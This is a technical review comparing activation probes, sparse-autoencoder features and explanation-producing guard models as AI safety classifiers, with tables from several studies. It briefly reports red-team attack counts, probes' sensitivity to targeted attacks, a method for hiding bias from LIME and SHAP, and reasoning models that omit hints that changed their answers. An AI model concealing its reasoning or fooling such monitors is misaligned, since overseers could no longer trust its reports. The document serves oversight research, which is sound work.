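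The full system's final decision gives the probe's score a weight of 55% and the larger classifier's score 45%. Combining them worked better than using either alone, because they tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records verdicts without acting on them. Out of every million exchanges, the probe sent about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system would have refused about 500, or 0.05%.

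Two earlier versions without a probe would have refused about 370 per million. Adding the probe therefore made the system slightly stricter, but the new system used one-eighth as much compute as the less demanding of the two earlier versions. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the rate on harmless queries, but it also includes any harmful exchanges that the system correctly flagged. The two rates should be close if harmful requests are rare. Neither measures how many harmful exchanges in real traffic got through.

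The evidence on robustness is thin. People attacking the final system found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the version without a probe. At that version's rate, attackers would have found 1.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is little evidence of improvement. Anthropic says probes are harder to fool than classifiers that read text. McKenzie and colleagues warn that linear probes are known to be sensitive to targeted attacks, though many of these attacks require access to the model's internals.

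Google DeepMind's cascade relies on the probe when its score is very low or very high and sends the prompts in between to Gemini. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, but the margins of error are wide.

Cascades make the interpretable part of the system less important to users. In Anthropic's month of traffic, the probe alone cleared about 94% of exchanges, but few people ask why a system let them through. Refusals, which users are more likely to question, depended partly on a large black-box model.

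### The false alarms in a matched test

Guan and colleagues compared probes with text classifiers under more equal conditions. They trained four kinds of probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, using 20,000 labeled exchanges. They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family to classify the text of the same exchanges, and included Qwen3Guard, a 4-billion-parameter classifier, used as released. They tested all of these on 829 responses that Qwen2.5-32B gave to adversarial prompts. Of the responses, 346 were harmful and 483 were safe.

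The researchers chose each threshold on separate responses, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%. The last column shows the actual rate on the test.

| Classifier | AUROC | Recall | Actual false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over tokens | 0.982 | 89.6% | 3.9% |
| Probe, last token only | 0.972 | 73.7% | 2.5% |
| Probe, best 16-token stretch | 0.971 | 92.8% | 6.8% |
| Probe, learned token weights | 0.965 | 85.5% | 3.9% |
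| Fine-tuned text classifier | 0.995 | 92.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1% | 2.1% |

The averaging probe's AUROC of 0.982 is close to the fine-tuned text classifier's 0.995, but at its threshold the probe would raise 39,000 false alarms on a million harmless exchanges, compared with 2,000 for the text classifier. The text classifier also caught more of the harmful responses.

These figures come from very few cases. The probe wrongly flagged about 19 of the 483 safe responses, and the text classifier flagged one. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 11,500 per million for the text classifier, and from about 24,000 to 61,000 per million for the probe. All 483 responses were replies to adversarial prompts, so ordinary conversations would probably cause fewer false alarms.

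Part of the gap may be due to luck in choosing the thresholds. Only 51 safe responses were available to set them, so a single false alarm is a 2% rate. A threshold that flags none of the 51 will on average flag one in 52 new safe responses, or 1.9%. It has about a one-in-eight chance of flagging 3.9% or more, and about a one-in-ten chance of flagging 0.2% or less. The twentyfold difference could therefore be much smaller with better-chosen thresholds.

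A second set of thresholds, aimed at 5%, allows a fairer comparison because recall was nearly equal, at 98.6% for the averaging probe and 98.3% for the fine-tuned text classifier. The probe's false positive rate was 19.0% (about 92 false alarms), and the text classifier's was 6.2% (about 30). This difference is more reliable, and it suggests that the probe raises about three times as many false alarms.

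The probes used activations from a model more than four times as large as the fine-tuned text classifier, which should have helped them. But training adjusted the text classifier's own network, while the probes relied on a network that nobody had trained to detect harm. A stricter test would fine-tune the 32-billion-parameter model itself as the black box, which would probably widen the gap.

One probe did better when Guan and colleagues scored responses as they appeared, a few words at a time. With new thresholds for this task, the probe that looks for the best 16-token stretch flagged 1.7% of 172 safe responses, compared with 5.8% for Qwen3Guard and 16.3% for the fine-tuned text classifier. It caught 91.3% of harmful responses, slightly fewer than Qwen3Guard's 94.8%. The fine-tuned classifier, which did very well on finished responses, caught only 57.5%. Qwen3Guard also needs about 760,000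 times as much extra computation as the probe, so a developer who wants to stop a response midway might choose the probe for both its accuracy and its low computation.

### After the main model changes

A probe depends on the activations of one version of the main model, whereas a text classifier can stay the same when a company updates that model. Shire and Kim's frozen probes, described in the first section, show that an update can multiply false alarms while barely changing AUROC.

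*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested which model updates damage linear probes. Duan trained probes on two small open models for four tasks, including detecting harmful prompts and private information, then ran the same probes on the models after each of twelve kinds of update. This gave 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and training run. They provide much less evidence than 2,520 independent tests would, because they all come from the same two models and twelve kinds of update.

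Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, lowered it that much in about 43% of cases, and in 54% when Duan fine-tuned a quantized model. Probes for private information declined most. For probes that detect harmful prompts, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 36% of all cases, and recall at a 1% false positive rate dropped by a median of ten percentage points.

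After the update, the activations usually still contained the information about harm. New probes trained on the updated model recovered most of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had mainly changed how the activations represent harm. In a follow-up test, Duan also repaired all 111 degraded probes by realigning the activations, without any new labels. Repair therefore takes little work once someone notices that a probe needs it.

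Using a probe on another model's output is also risky. Guan and colleagues fed responses from a model with 1.5 billion parameters through the 32-billion-parameter model and applied the same probes. The averaging probe's AUROC dropped from 0.982 to 0.844, while the fine-tuned text classifier's fell only from 0.995 to 0.968. The probe also loses its main advantage in this setup, because the large model has to process every response just to produce the activations.

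### Giving the inputs names

A single activation often responds to several unrelated kinds of text, which is why it has no useful name. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of features f, sometimes with a million entries, and then tries to rebuild x from f. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding x, and the second keeps most features at zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. A language model then reads texts that activate a feature strongly and writes a short description of what they have in common.

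A classifier can take a weighted sum of these features instead of the raw activations. Ideally, a moderator could then see that the classifier flagged a prompt mostly for "requests for laboratory instructions". This resembles a concept bottleneck, except that the concepts come from the model and are named afterward.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 tasks. Most of the tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines or grammatical sentences, were unrelated to safety. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. These classifiers outperformed a logistic regression on the raw activations in only 2.2% of the tasks.

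The researchers then tested whether features would help someone who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. That person would have picked a feature classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and their average AUROC would have been slightly lower than if they had never tried features. Features also didn't help on average when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. The differences in these tests were mostly small, so feature classifiers were often nearly as accurate as the alternatives, but they gave no advantage.

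An earlier Anthropic note by Bricken and colleagues (2024) reported a slight advantage for features. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the note used one dataset and a weak comparison. It took the highest value anywhere in the text for both features and raw activations, which makes sense for features but works poorly for raw activations. In Kantamneni and colleagues' own tests, features won on 19.6% of tasks when only the features used the whole text, but on 8.7% when the ordinary probes also had a good way to use it. They mention another study that found an advantage for features on safety data, but it compared features only with probes that read a single token.

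Features did best in a recent study of a different problem, detecting AI-written text. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small version of Google's open model Gemma as a black-box detector. They then built detectors from named features, some taken from the fine-tuned model and some from the original. They kept a feature only if another language model could use its description to predict how strongly each of 50 documents would activate it, with a correlation of at least 0.7 between the predicted and real values.

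| Detector | F1, familiar texts | F1, new texts | Recall at 5% false positives, new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned black box | 98.0 | 75.2 | 53.2% |
| Named features, fine-tuned model | 96.8 | 75.4 | 49.1% |
| Named features, original model | 91.0 | 92.2 | 89.2% |
| Grammar and punctuation counts | 77.9 | 72.0 | 33.6% |

Named features from the fine-tuned model came within about one point of the black box on familiar texts. Features from the original model did far better than the black box on new texts, but Dugan and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include an ordinary probe on the original model. The gain may therefore come from using a model that hadn't been fine-tuned on one collection of texts, and have little to do with sparse features.

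The names helped the researchers find shortcuts. All the trained detectors were nearly perfect at spotting AI-written peer reviews of scientific papers, which made the researchers suspicious. One of the most influential features was a double colon after a bold heading, which appeared in over 54,000 reviews by GPT-4o and only 11 by people. Someone in charge of the detector could see that feature and decide whether formatting should count.

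Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar shortcut in other data, where AI-written texts were more likely to end with a period. They also found it without a sparse autoencoder, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens and looking at where it scored highest. The autoencoder's features make this kind of search more convenient, and they can show several shortcuts separately, while an ordinary probe mixes them into one score.

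Feature descriptions are often wrong or too broad. One feature almost perfectly identified places in Italy, with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature's description, "mentions of living rooms", looked accurate, but the feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and only 0.64 on French ones because it responded to the English phrase.

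Passing a test doesn't guarantee that a feature's name is accurate. In an informal check of some of their features, Dugan and colleagues found that about half had almost perfect descriptions. The other descriptions were too broad, covering cases that didn't activate the feature as well as those that did. Suppose a safety classifier had a feature called "questions about viruses" that responded only to questions about growing them. A moderator who read the name might remove the feature for being too broad, and the classifier would lose one of its better signals.

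## Whether explanations of black-box classifiers can be trusted

If a safety team could reliably explain a black box, it could keep the most accurate classifier and still understand its decisions. But the wrongly named features in the last section show that a plausible description can be wrong. Rudin goes further, arguing that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere.

### Complete and partial explanations

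Rudin points out that if an explanation matched the black box on every possible input, people could use the explanation by itself and discard the black box. If they still need the black box, the explanation must differ from it on some inputs. When an explanation is wrong 10% of the time, someone who can't tell which 10% can't fully trust the explanation or the black box.

The argument works against explanations that imitate the whole classifier, such as a short rule list fitted to a network's outputs. Many explanations describe much less of the classifier's behavior. A developer might find that deleting the word "virus" lowers one prompt's score from 0.8 to 0.3. That finding is accurate, and a moderator can use it to question whether the word should count for so much, but it isn't enough to label other prompts. The 90% figure is also less worrying than it sounds, because a developer who has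 both the classifier and the model that imitates it can run them on the same prompt and ignore the explanation whenever their labels differ.

A harder problem is that two models can give the same answer for different reasons. Rudin's example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, with race among its inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. But COMPAS may not use race at all. Its formula appears to depend nonlinearly on age, which a linear model can't capture. Because race is correlated with both age and criminal history in these data, it may have made up for part of what the linear model missed.

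An invented case shows how far wrong this can go. A score falls steadily from 8 at age 20 to 4 at age 40, then stays at 4. It depends only on age. In the data, everyone in group A is 20 or 60 years old, and everyone in group B is 40. The following linear model reproduces every score exactly:

score = 10 − 0.1 × age − 2 (if in group B)

Under the linear model, the score appears to favor group B, but group is not an input to the score. Someone could expose the error by scoring a 40-year-old from group A, for whom the linear model predicts 6 and the real score is 4. ProPublica could not run such a test because the COMPAS formula is secret.

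High agreement with a classifier on past cases therefore doesn't show that an explanation uses the same inputs. Rudin suggests calling such explanations "summaries of predictions" instead. ProPublica could then have reported that race helps a linear model predict COMPAS scores, which may be true even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

### LIME and SHAP on a two-word prompt

LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, need only the black box's outputs. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, applied both to a safety classifier. Their version of LIME works in four steps:

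1. Make 1,500 copies of the prompt, each with a random set of words deleted.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a simple sum that predicts the score from which words are present. Each word's weight in that sum is its part of the explanation.

SHAP also removes words, but it calculates their contributions with a formula from game theory, the Shapley value. If the words are added back one at a time, each one changes the score by an amount that depends on which words are already there, so SHAP averages each word's change over every possible order. The contributions add up to the difference between the prompt's score and the score of an empty text. A 20-word prompt has over a million possible subsets of words, so in practice SHAP estimates the averages.

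Suppose a network gives these scores to "kill process" and its parts:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| "kill" | 0.8 |
| "process" | 0.3 |
| "kill process" | 0.4 |

Adding "kill" first raises the score by 0.5, and adding it after "process" raises the score by 0.1, so its Shapley value is the average, +0.3. Adding "process" first has no effect, and adding it after "kill" lowers the score by 0.4, so its value is −0.2. The two values sum to 0.1, which is the total rise from 0.3 to 0.4.

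LIME can give a different answer. If it gives the empty text almost no weight, because that is the least similar to the original, the best fit is about +0.1 for "kill" and −0.4 for "process". LIME then ranks "process" as the more important word while SHAP ranks "kill" higher, though both are computed correctly. The rankings differ because this version of LIME measures the effect of removing one word from the full prompt, while SHAP averages a word's effect over different contexts.

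*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) cites work by Krishna and colleagues as evidence that explanation methods routinely disagree about which inputs drive a prediction. A moderator who sees a word highlighted by one of these methods therefore needs to know what that method measured.

Two different classifiers can also have the same explanation. In a second network, "kill" might always add 0.3 to the score and "process" always subtract 0.2. Its SHAP values for "kill process" would be identical to the first network's, but it would score "kill" alone at 0.6 instead of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, only the first network would flag "kill" alone.

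Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest owner can design a biased classifier so that LIME and SHAP fail to reveal the bias. An outside auditor therefore can't rely on these methods alone to clear a company's classifier.

### Heat maps

For images, a common kind of explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a network's output. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog. One is supposed to explain why the animal might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a transverse flute, but they look almost the same. The maps show which parts of the image affect the output but not how the network uses them. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

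In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation maps for an image network by replacing its learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. A map that reflected what the network had learned should have changed as a result. Some methods produced very different maps, but others, including guided backpropagation, kept producing much the same map after the upper layers were random. Such maps mostly trace edges in the photograph, which is why they can look convincing.

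Highlighted words in a prompt can similarly mislead. "Virus" is a sensible word to highlight in a request about a virus experiment, so a reader may accept the highlight without evidence of how the classifier used the word.

### Predictions rebuilt from explanations

Selbæk and Hammer provide the best recent evidence for keeping a black box and explaining it. They reasoned that people should be able to predict a model's outputs from an explanation that describes how the model uses its inputs. They tested SHAP, LIME and two methods that draw a curve for each input. A partial dependence curve shows the model's average prediction when an input is set to a given value in every case. Accumulated local effects (ALE) builds its curve from the effects of small changes around the values that occur in the data.

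SHAP and LIME explain one case at a time, so Selbæk and Hammer grouped cases with similar values of an input and averaged that input's contributions to get a curve. For all four methods, they predicted new cases by adding up one value from each curve. They adjusted only the overall level of the predictions, because a more flexible model could have learned things not in the explanation, and those would have been wrongly credited to the explanation.

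They used 13 real datasets, four kinds of black box and 20 random splits of each dataset. Eight of the datasets involve predicting a category. The table shows how well each model predicted the real outcomes on those eight:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Black box, average of four kinds | 0.917 |
| Additive model trained on the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
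| Linear model trained on the data | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

In this comparison, the additive model's accuracy is 0.017 lower than the black boxes' average of 0.917. The gap may be larger against the best black box for each dataset, since that average covers four kinds of black box. The predictions rebuilt from SHAP are almost as good as the additive model's. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that people who use a black box with explanations keep its accuracy and give up little of what an interpretable model would have shown them. They add that their results don't settle the debate with Rudin, which is also about matters such as whether people can contest a decision.

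When the inputs are statistically independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is provably the best additive approximation of the black box. The curves miss only interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another, and no additive model could capture those either. By this measure, explaining a black box with one curve per input leaves out the same information as training an additive model.

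But an additive model doesn't use the missing information, whereas the black box does, which is probably why it is more accurate. In the bicycle rental example from an earlier section, 8 a.m. added 246 rentals on a working day and subtracted 122 on a day off. If a black box learned exactly that, and five days in seven were working days, its partial dependence curve would show 8 a.m. adding about 141 rentals. That explanation has the wrong sign for a Sunday, when the black box subtracts 122. An additive model with the same curve would make a worse prediction for Sunday, but the curve would accurately show how it made that prediction.

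The rebuilt models also copy the black box less closely than the AUROC figures might suggest. Across all 13 datasets, the SHAP version reproduced about 80% of the variation in the black box's scores, compared with 71% for ALE, 70% for partial dependence and 54% for LIME. The SHAP figure may understate how useful SHAP is for explaining a single case, because the SHAP values for that case always add up to the black box's score, and averaging them into curves loses some of that detail.

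Correlated inputs cause further errors. A partial dependence curve for height might include the prediction for a person who is two meters tall and weighs 40 kilograms, and a neural network's predictions can be erratic for combinations that were rare in its training data. Selbæk and Hammer estimate that the resulting loss is only 1% to 2% at the correlations typical of such data. They base this on how much the match improves on artificial data when they stretch or shrink each curve to fit. On their real data, the same adjustment raised the match for partial dependence from 70% to 80.5%, so the typical loss could be a good deal larger.

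They also left out one real dataset because the partial dependence curves for one kind of black box failed so badly on it that the errors dominated every average. They disclose this, but an overseer would want to know about rare, severe failures as well as the average.

The software that generates explanations can also introduce errors. Selbæk and Hammer found that in one mode, the standard LIME program stores two copies of its weights with opposite signs, and the copy a programmer would naturally choose is the reversed one. Using it would make every harmful word look harmless. They caught the mistake during development. Their code now runs LIME on a model whose score is known to rise with one input and checks that this input gets a positive weight, a test any safety team could copy.

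The study is good evidence that explanations of black-box models trained on ordinary tables can capture most of what the models have learned. Text is likely to be harder. The dataset closest to a safety classifier's task is for detecting spam, and it records how often certain words appear in emails. With whole sentences, a single curve for "kill" would have to average over uses as different as killing a person and killing a computer process.

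### Quality scores that reward damage

A developer choosing between explanations might rely on a standard quality measure, but some of these measures give better scores to worse explanations. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged their explanations and checked how often each measure gave the original the better score. Choosing at random would be correct 50% of the time. In one version of the test, they added random noise about as large as each curve's own variation. In another, they shuffled the values along each curve, so that the effect of a low value might end up at a high one.

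| Measure | Preferred original to noisy version | Preferred original to shuffled version |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Match of rebuilt predictions | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 88.7% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 36.1% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 33.3% | 28.3% |

Faithfulness correlation replaces some inputs with average values and checks whether the score changes as the explanation predicts. Infidelity makes a similar check with small random changes, and the shuffled curves usually did better on it. Shuffling does not change the sizes of the effects, and according to Selbæk and Hammer, infidelity mostly measures those sizes.

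Sparseness and complexity scores improve when an explanation concentrates on a few inputs. Noise tends to exaggerate the importance of an arbitrary input, which makes the explanation more concentrated and improves both scores. Neither score is meant to measure faithfulness, but developers may report them next to scores that are. A safety team that preferred explanations with one or two brightly highlighted words could therefore choose the less faithful ones.

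Even max-sensitivity, which did well in this test, only measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation method that always highlighted the first word of the prompt would be perfectly stable but wouldn't show how the classifier made its decisions.

### Words highlighted by the classifier itself

Some safety classifiers produce their own explanations, so they don't need a separate program to do it. LEG, a classifier built by Islam and Surdeanu, has two outputs that share a language model. One labels the prompt as safe or unsafe, and the other labels each word.

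GPT-4o-mini supplied the word labels for training. Islam and Surdeanu asked it why each prompt was safe and then why the same prompt was unsafe. If it gave the correct label both times, they kept the words it named in both answers. This gave them word labels for about two-thirds of the prompts in two datasets and 86% in the third. A human expert's choices agreed only moderately with GPT-4o-mini's, mostly because the expert marked longer phrases.

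They compared LEG with the same network trained only to label prompts. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over three training runs:

| Dataset | Large, with words | Large, label only | Small, with words | Small, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.54 | 87.37 | 86.56 | 87.37 |
| WildGuardMix | 87.74 | 87.08 | 86.87 | 87.23 |
| ToxicChat | 78.58 | 74.51 | 68.67 | 76.57 |

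The large version, with 304 million parameters, lost no accuracy by highlighting words. The small version, with 86 million, scored slightly lower on two datasets and eight points lower on ToxicChat. Most of the ToxicChat drop came from a badly placed threshold, and a better one raised the F1 to 75.

This comparison is fair, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy an interpretable model loses, because the word labels don't restrict the decision. Unlike a concept bottleneck, which works in two stages, LEG produces its word labels and its decision in parallel, so it could highlight "kill" while basing the decision on something else.

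Islam and Surdeanu tested whether LEG's explanations are faithful by masking the words it had most confidently marked as unsafe and running the classifier again. On AEGIS2.0, the large version's F1 fell from 87.8 to 66.1 with one word masked, 50.3 with two and 37.8 with three. They take this drop as confirmation that the explanations are faithful.

The test shows that the highlighted words matter to the verdict, but Islam and Surdeanu report no results for masking random words, so some of the drop could come from damaging the prompt. Masking can also make a prompt harmless. A good classifier should let through "How do I kill my neighbor?" without the word "kill", yet the test still counts it as harmful. A person who had never seen LEG could highlight the obviously dangerous words, and masking those would lower F1 too. A better test would check whether LEG's highlights affect its verdict more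 than that person's do.

The highlights also don't cover everything that LEG uses. For a version trained on WildGuardMix, removing the top three words lowered F1 on that dataset from 88.0 to 77.7, so most of its correct verdicts must have had support beyond those words. Keeping only the highlighted words and checking whether the verdict stays the same would show how much the highlights leave out.

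Islam and Surdeanu also applied LIME and SHAP to the label-only network and compared the highlighted words with GPT-4o-mini's labels. On AEGIS2.0, LIME's F1 was 32 and SHAP's was 46, compared with 80 for LEG. They conclude that post-hoc methods are less effective, but the comparison measures agreement with GPT-4o-mini about which words are dangerous, and LEG had learned from the same kind of labels. If the network was reacting to an irrelevant word, a faithful explanation would highlight that word and score lower as a result.

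### Reasons written after the label

Other safety classifiers write out explanations for their labels. Wen, Zhou and colleagues built one of these, ThinkGuard, on Meta's Llama Guard 3 (*ThinkGuard*, 2025). It first labels an exchange as safe or unsafe, then lists any categories of harm, and finally writes a critique that justifies the label. Because the critique comes after the label, it can't have produced the label.

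ThinkGuard's training method makes this more worrying. Wen and colleagues gave larger models the correct label for each exchange, asked them to explain it, and trained ThinkGuard on the results. ThinkGuard has thus learned to defend well whatever label comes first. A developer could test this by forcing wrong labels and having people judge the explanations. If these were as persuasive as explanations of correct labels, a persuasive explanation would be no evidence that a label is right.

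A critique generated after the classifier's decision can still be accurate, because the same network produces both and may use the same information for each. But generating them in this order doesn't guarantee that the critique is accurate.

Learning to write critiques seems to have improved the labels. On BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers, ThinkGuard was 81.2% accurate, compared with 79.1% for the same base model trained on labels alone. When Wen and colleagues put the explanation before the label, so that it could affect the label, accuracy was 78.1%. This more trustworthy order was 3.1 points less accurate, but one comparison on one dataset isn't enough to show how large that loss usually is.

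A team at Alibaba made the same choice for speed. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that gives its verdict as the first token it generates and uses that token's probability as its confidence. An operator can stop the model there or let it go on to write an explanation. The verdict is the same either way, although the paper presents the explanation as exposing the model's underlying reasoning.

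### Reasons written before the label

GuardReasoner, a 2025 classifier by Liu and colleagues, writes out its reasoning before giving a label, so the label can depend on the reasoning but doesn't necessarily. Islam and Surdeanu object that the reasoning isn't guaranteed to be faithful.

Earlier experiments on general language models give reason to doubt such explanations. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models can write plausible reasoning that leaves out what influenced their answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found the same in models trained to reason at length (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). They added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

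A developer could run the same test on a safety classifier by adding a phrase that shouldn't affect the label, such as "for a novel I'm writing", to a set of prompts. Among the prompts whose label changes, they could count how often the written reasons mention the phrase. This would catch omissions that a developer couldn't find by reading the reasons alone.

A safety classifier's written reasoning does not always match its label. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, built a classifier named ARBITER that writes the best case that a prompt is safe and the best case that it is unsafe, then compares the two in a short deliberation before giving its label. Two people read its reasoning for 200 prompts from AEGIS2.0 and found that in about 15% of cases the deliberation did not match the label that followed.

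Some of those deliberations may have stopped before reaching a conclusion, since ARBITER has only 40 tokens for this step. But the label also seems to be right more often than the deliberation. The deliberation reached the correct conclusion for about 80% of the prompts, while ARBITER's error rates on the full test set imply that its labels would be right for about 86% of a sample split evenly between safe and unsafe prompts. The network must be getting some of its accuracy from information that isn't in the deliberation.

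Islam and colleagues also trained versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model with and without reasoning. The F1 scores below are for test prompts from the same source as the training data:

| Version | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, ordinary training | 83.9 | 88.0 | 81.3 |
| Both cases argued, ordinary training | 77.8 | 84.0 | 70.8 |
| Both cases argued, new training method | 87.1 | 88.9 | 82.2 |

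With ordinary training, writing out the arguments lowered F1 by 4 to 10 points. Islam and colleagues attribute the drop to ordinary training counting every token equally, so that a long argument outweighs the label, the one word that matters most. Their new method gives the label ten times as much weight as the reasoning, which more than made up for the loss. They don't report results for the new method without reasoning, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing to the improvement. Writing out the reasoning also made the classifier about ten times slower.

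### Reasons rebuilt on request

A follow-up system, LR-Guard, suggests that a classifier can do without the written argument. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) replaced ARBITER's text with 32 special tokens that the network processes all at once. Eight stand for the safe case, eight for the unsafe case and sixteen for the deliberation. LR-Guard's F1 was within 1.5 points of ARBITER's in all nine combinations of training and test data, and higher in six. LR-Guard took half a second per prompt, while ARBITER took almost ten seconds.

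If a moderator wants reasons, a separate component turns the network's internal state at those tokens into sentences after the verdict, without affecting it. The researchers trained this component to reproduce what ARBITER had written about the same prompts, and most of their checks measure how well it does so. One person compared LR-Guard's explanations with ARBITER's for 100 prompts and judged that LR-Guard had preserved all three parts of the reasoning in 72% of them. That is a good score for imitation, but it measures how closely LR-Guard's text resembles ARBITER's argument, which may itself have had little to do with ARBITER's label.

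Another experiment showed that the 32 tokens do influence LR-Guard's verdict. Islam and colleagues replaced LR-Guard's internal state at those tokens with the state from a different prompt. LR-Guard generally became less confident in the correct answer when the other prompt had the opposite label, and more confident on average when it had the same label.

The experiment didn't test whether the rebuilt sentences describe that influence correctly. In the check of 100 prompts, the rebuilt deliberation agreed with LR-Guard's label on 85. On the other 15, a moderator would have read an argument that didn't support the decision. A stronger test would change the internal state until the verdict flips, then rebuild the deliberation and see whether it changes to match.

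## What the people who oversee a classifier need to know about it

Five kinds of people commonly oversee a safety classifier, and they need different things from it. An explanation that doesn't fit the label 15% of the time can still be useful to an engineer, who can treat it as a hint and test it. It could be worse than nothing for a user appealing a block, who might spend the whole appeal arguing against a reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

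| Overseer | Question | One decision or the whole model | How faithful the answer must be | Designs that can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Does the classifier keep making the same mistake? | Whole model | Moderately, because tests can check it | Most designs; named concepts are the easiest to search |
| Policy owner | Which decisions will change if I change this rule? | Whole model | Very, unless a trial on past prompts replaces it | Rule lists, scorecards, concept bottlenecks |
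| Reviewer | Was this flag right? | One decision | Less than for the others, because the reviewer can read the exchange | Any design that points to the relevant passage and rule |
| User | Why did you block me, and what would change your mind? | One decision | Very, unless a person decides the appeal afresh | Rule lists, concept bottlenecks, or a human reviewer |
| Auditor or regulator | Does the classifier do what the company claims, for everyone? | Whole model, plus a sample of decisions | Very, because the company may choose what to show | Any design for measuring errors; readable ones for finding unsuspected faults |

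### A question about heart pills

Suppose someone types, "My father took his heart pills twice this morning. How dangerous is that?" A safety classifier wrongly blocks the question as a request about self-harm. If the classifier is a concept bottleneck with a threshold of 0.5, its record of the decision might look like this (all numbers are invented):

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
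| Mentions more than the normal dose | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Intends self-harm | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Someone needs urgent help | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.03 |
| Total | | | 0.67 |

A probe would give a single score and the tokens that raised it most, perhaps "twice" and "dangerous". A black-box classifier that gives written reasons might generate the explanation that the user wants to know how harmful an overdose is, and that the answer could help someone hurt themselves.

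The engineer wants to know whether this is happening to other people. The concept scores point to a likely fault, since someone clearly needs urgent help but the network scored that concept at only 0.1. With a score of 0.9, the total would have been 0.43 and the question would have gone through. The engineer can search for other blocked questions with the same pattern and read a hundred of them. The probe gives the engineer less to search for, though they could look for harmless questions in which "twice" scores highly. The written reason suggests that the model missed the emergency, which the engineer can test quickly by making the emergency more explicit and running the classifier again.

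The policy owner may decide that mentioning a large dose should count for less. Lowering that weight from 0.6 to 0.4 reduces each total by 0.2 times the prompt's score on the concept. This question would drop to 0.49 and pass, while a prompt that scores zero on the concept would be unaffected. SafetyAnalyst's adjustable weights allow similar changes, which a hospital might want. With the weights Li and colleagues fitted, a benefit counts 7.59% as much as a comparable harm, so it takes about 13 benefits to offset one harm. A probe has no separate weight for large doses. The policy owner could raise its threshold, which would also let through unrelated harmful prompts, or have engineers train a new probe on relabeled examples. A model that gives written reasons offers the policy owner nothing to adjust unless it works from a written policy.

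The reviewer can see almost immediately that the question is about an accident, so they hardly need an explanation. In a 50-page conversation, the probe's token scores could save time by pointing to the right passage. The concept scores show which judgment to check, as does the written reason if it is accurate. Some products give reviewers much less information. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide suggests using its classifier's categories and category scores in human-review queues, so a reviewer might see a high score for self-harm without knowing what caused it.

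The user would learn the most from the concept classifier, because "urgent help: no" is a specific mistake they could dispute. The probe's highlighted words would tell them little except which words to avoid. They could dispute the written reason, but it might not be what caused the block. A company can avoid this problem by having a person decide the appeal from scratch and explain that decision. Users don't always reach an appeal, though. In an undated post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Moderation cannot be appealed, is this an OpenAI trick?*, someone whose image request was rejected reports receiving only the category "sexual", a request number and a link to a help page, and finding no way to appeal there.

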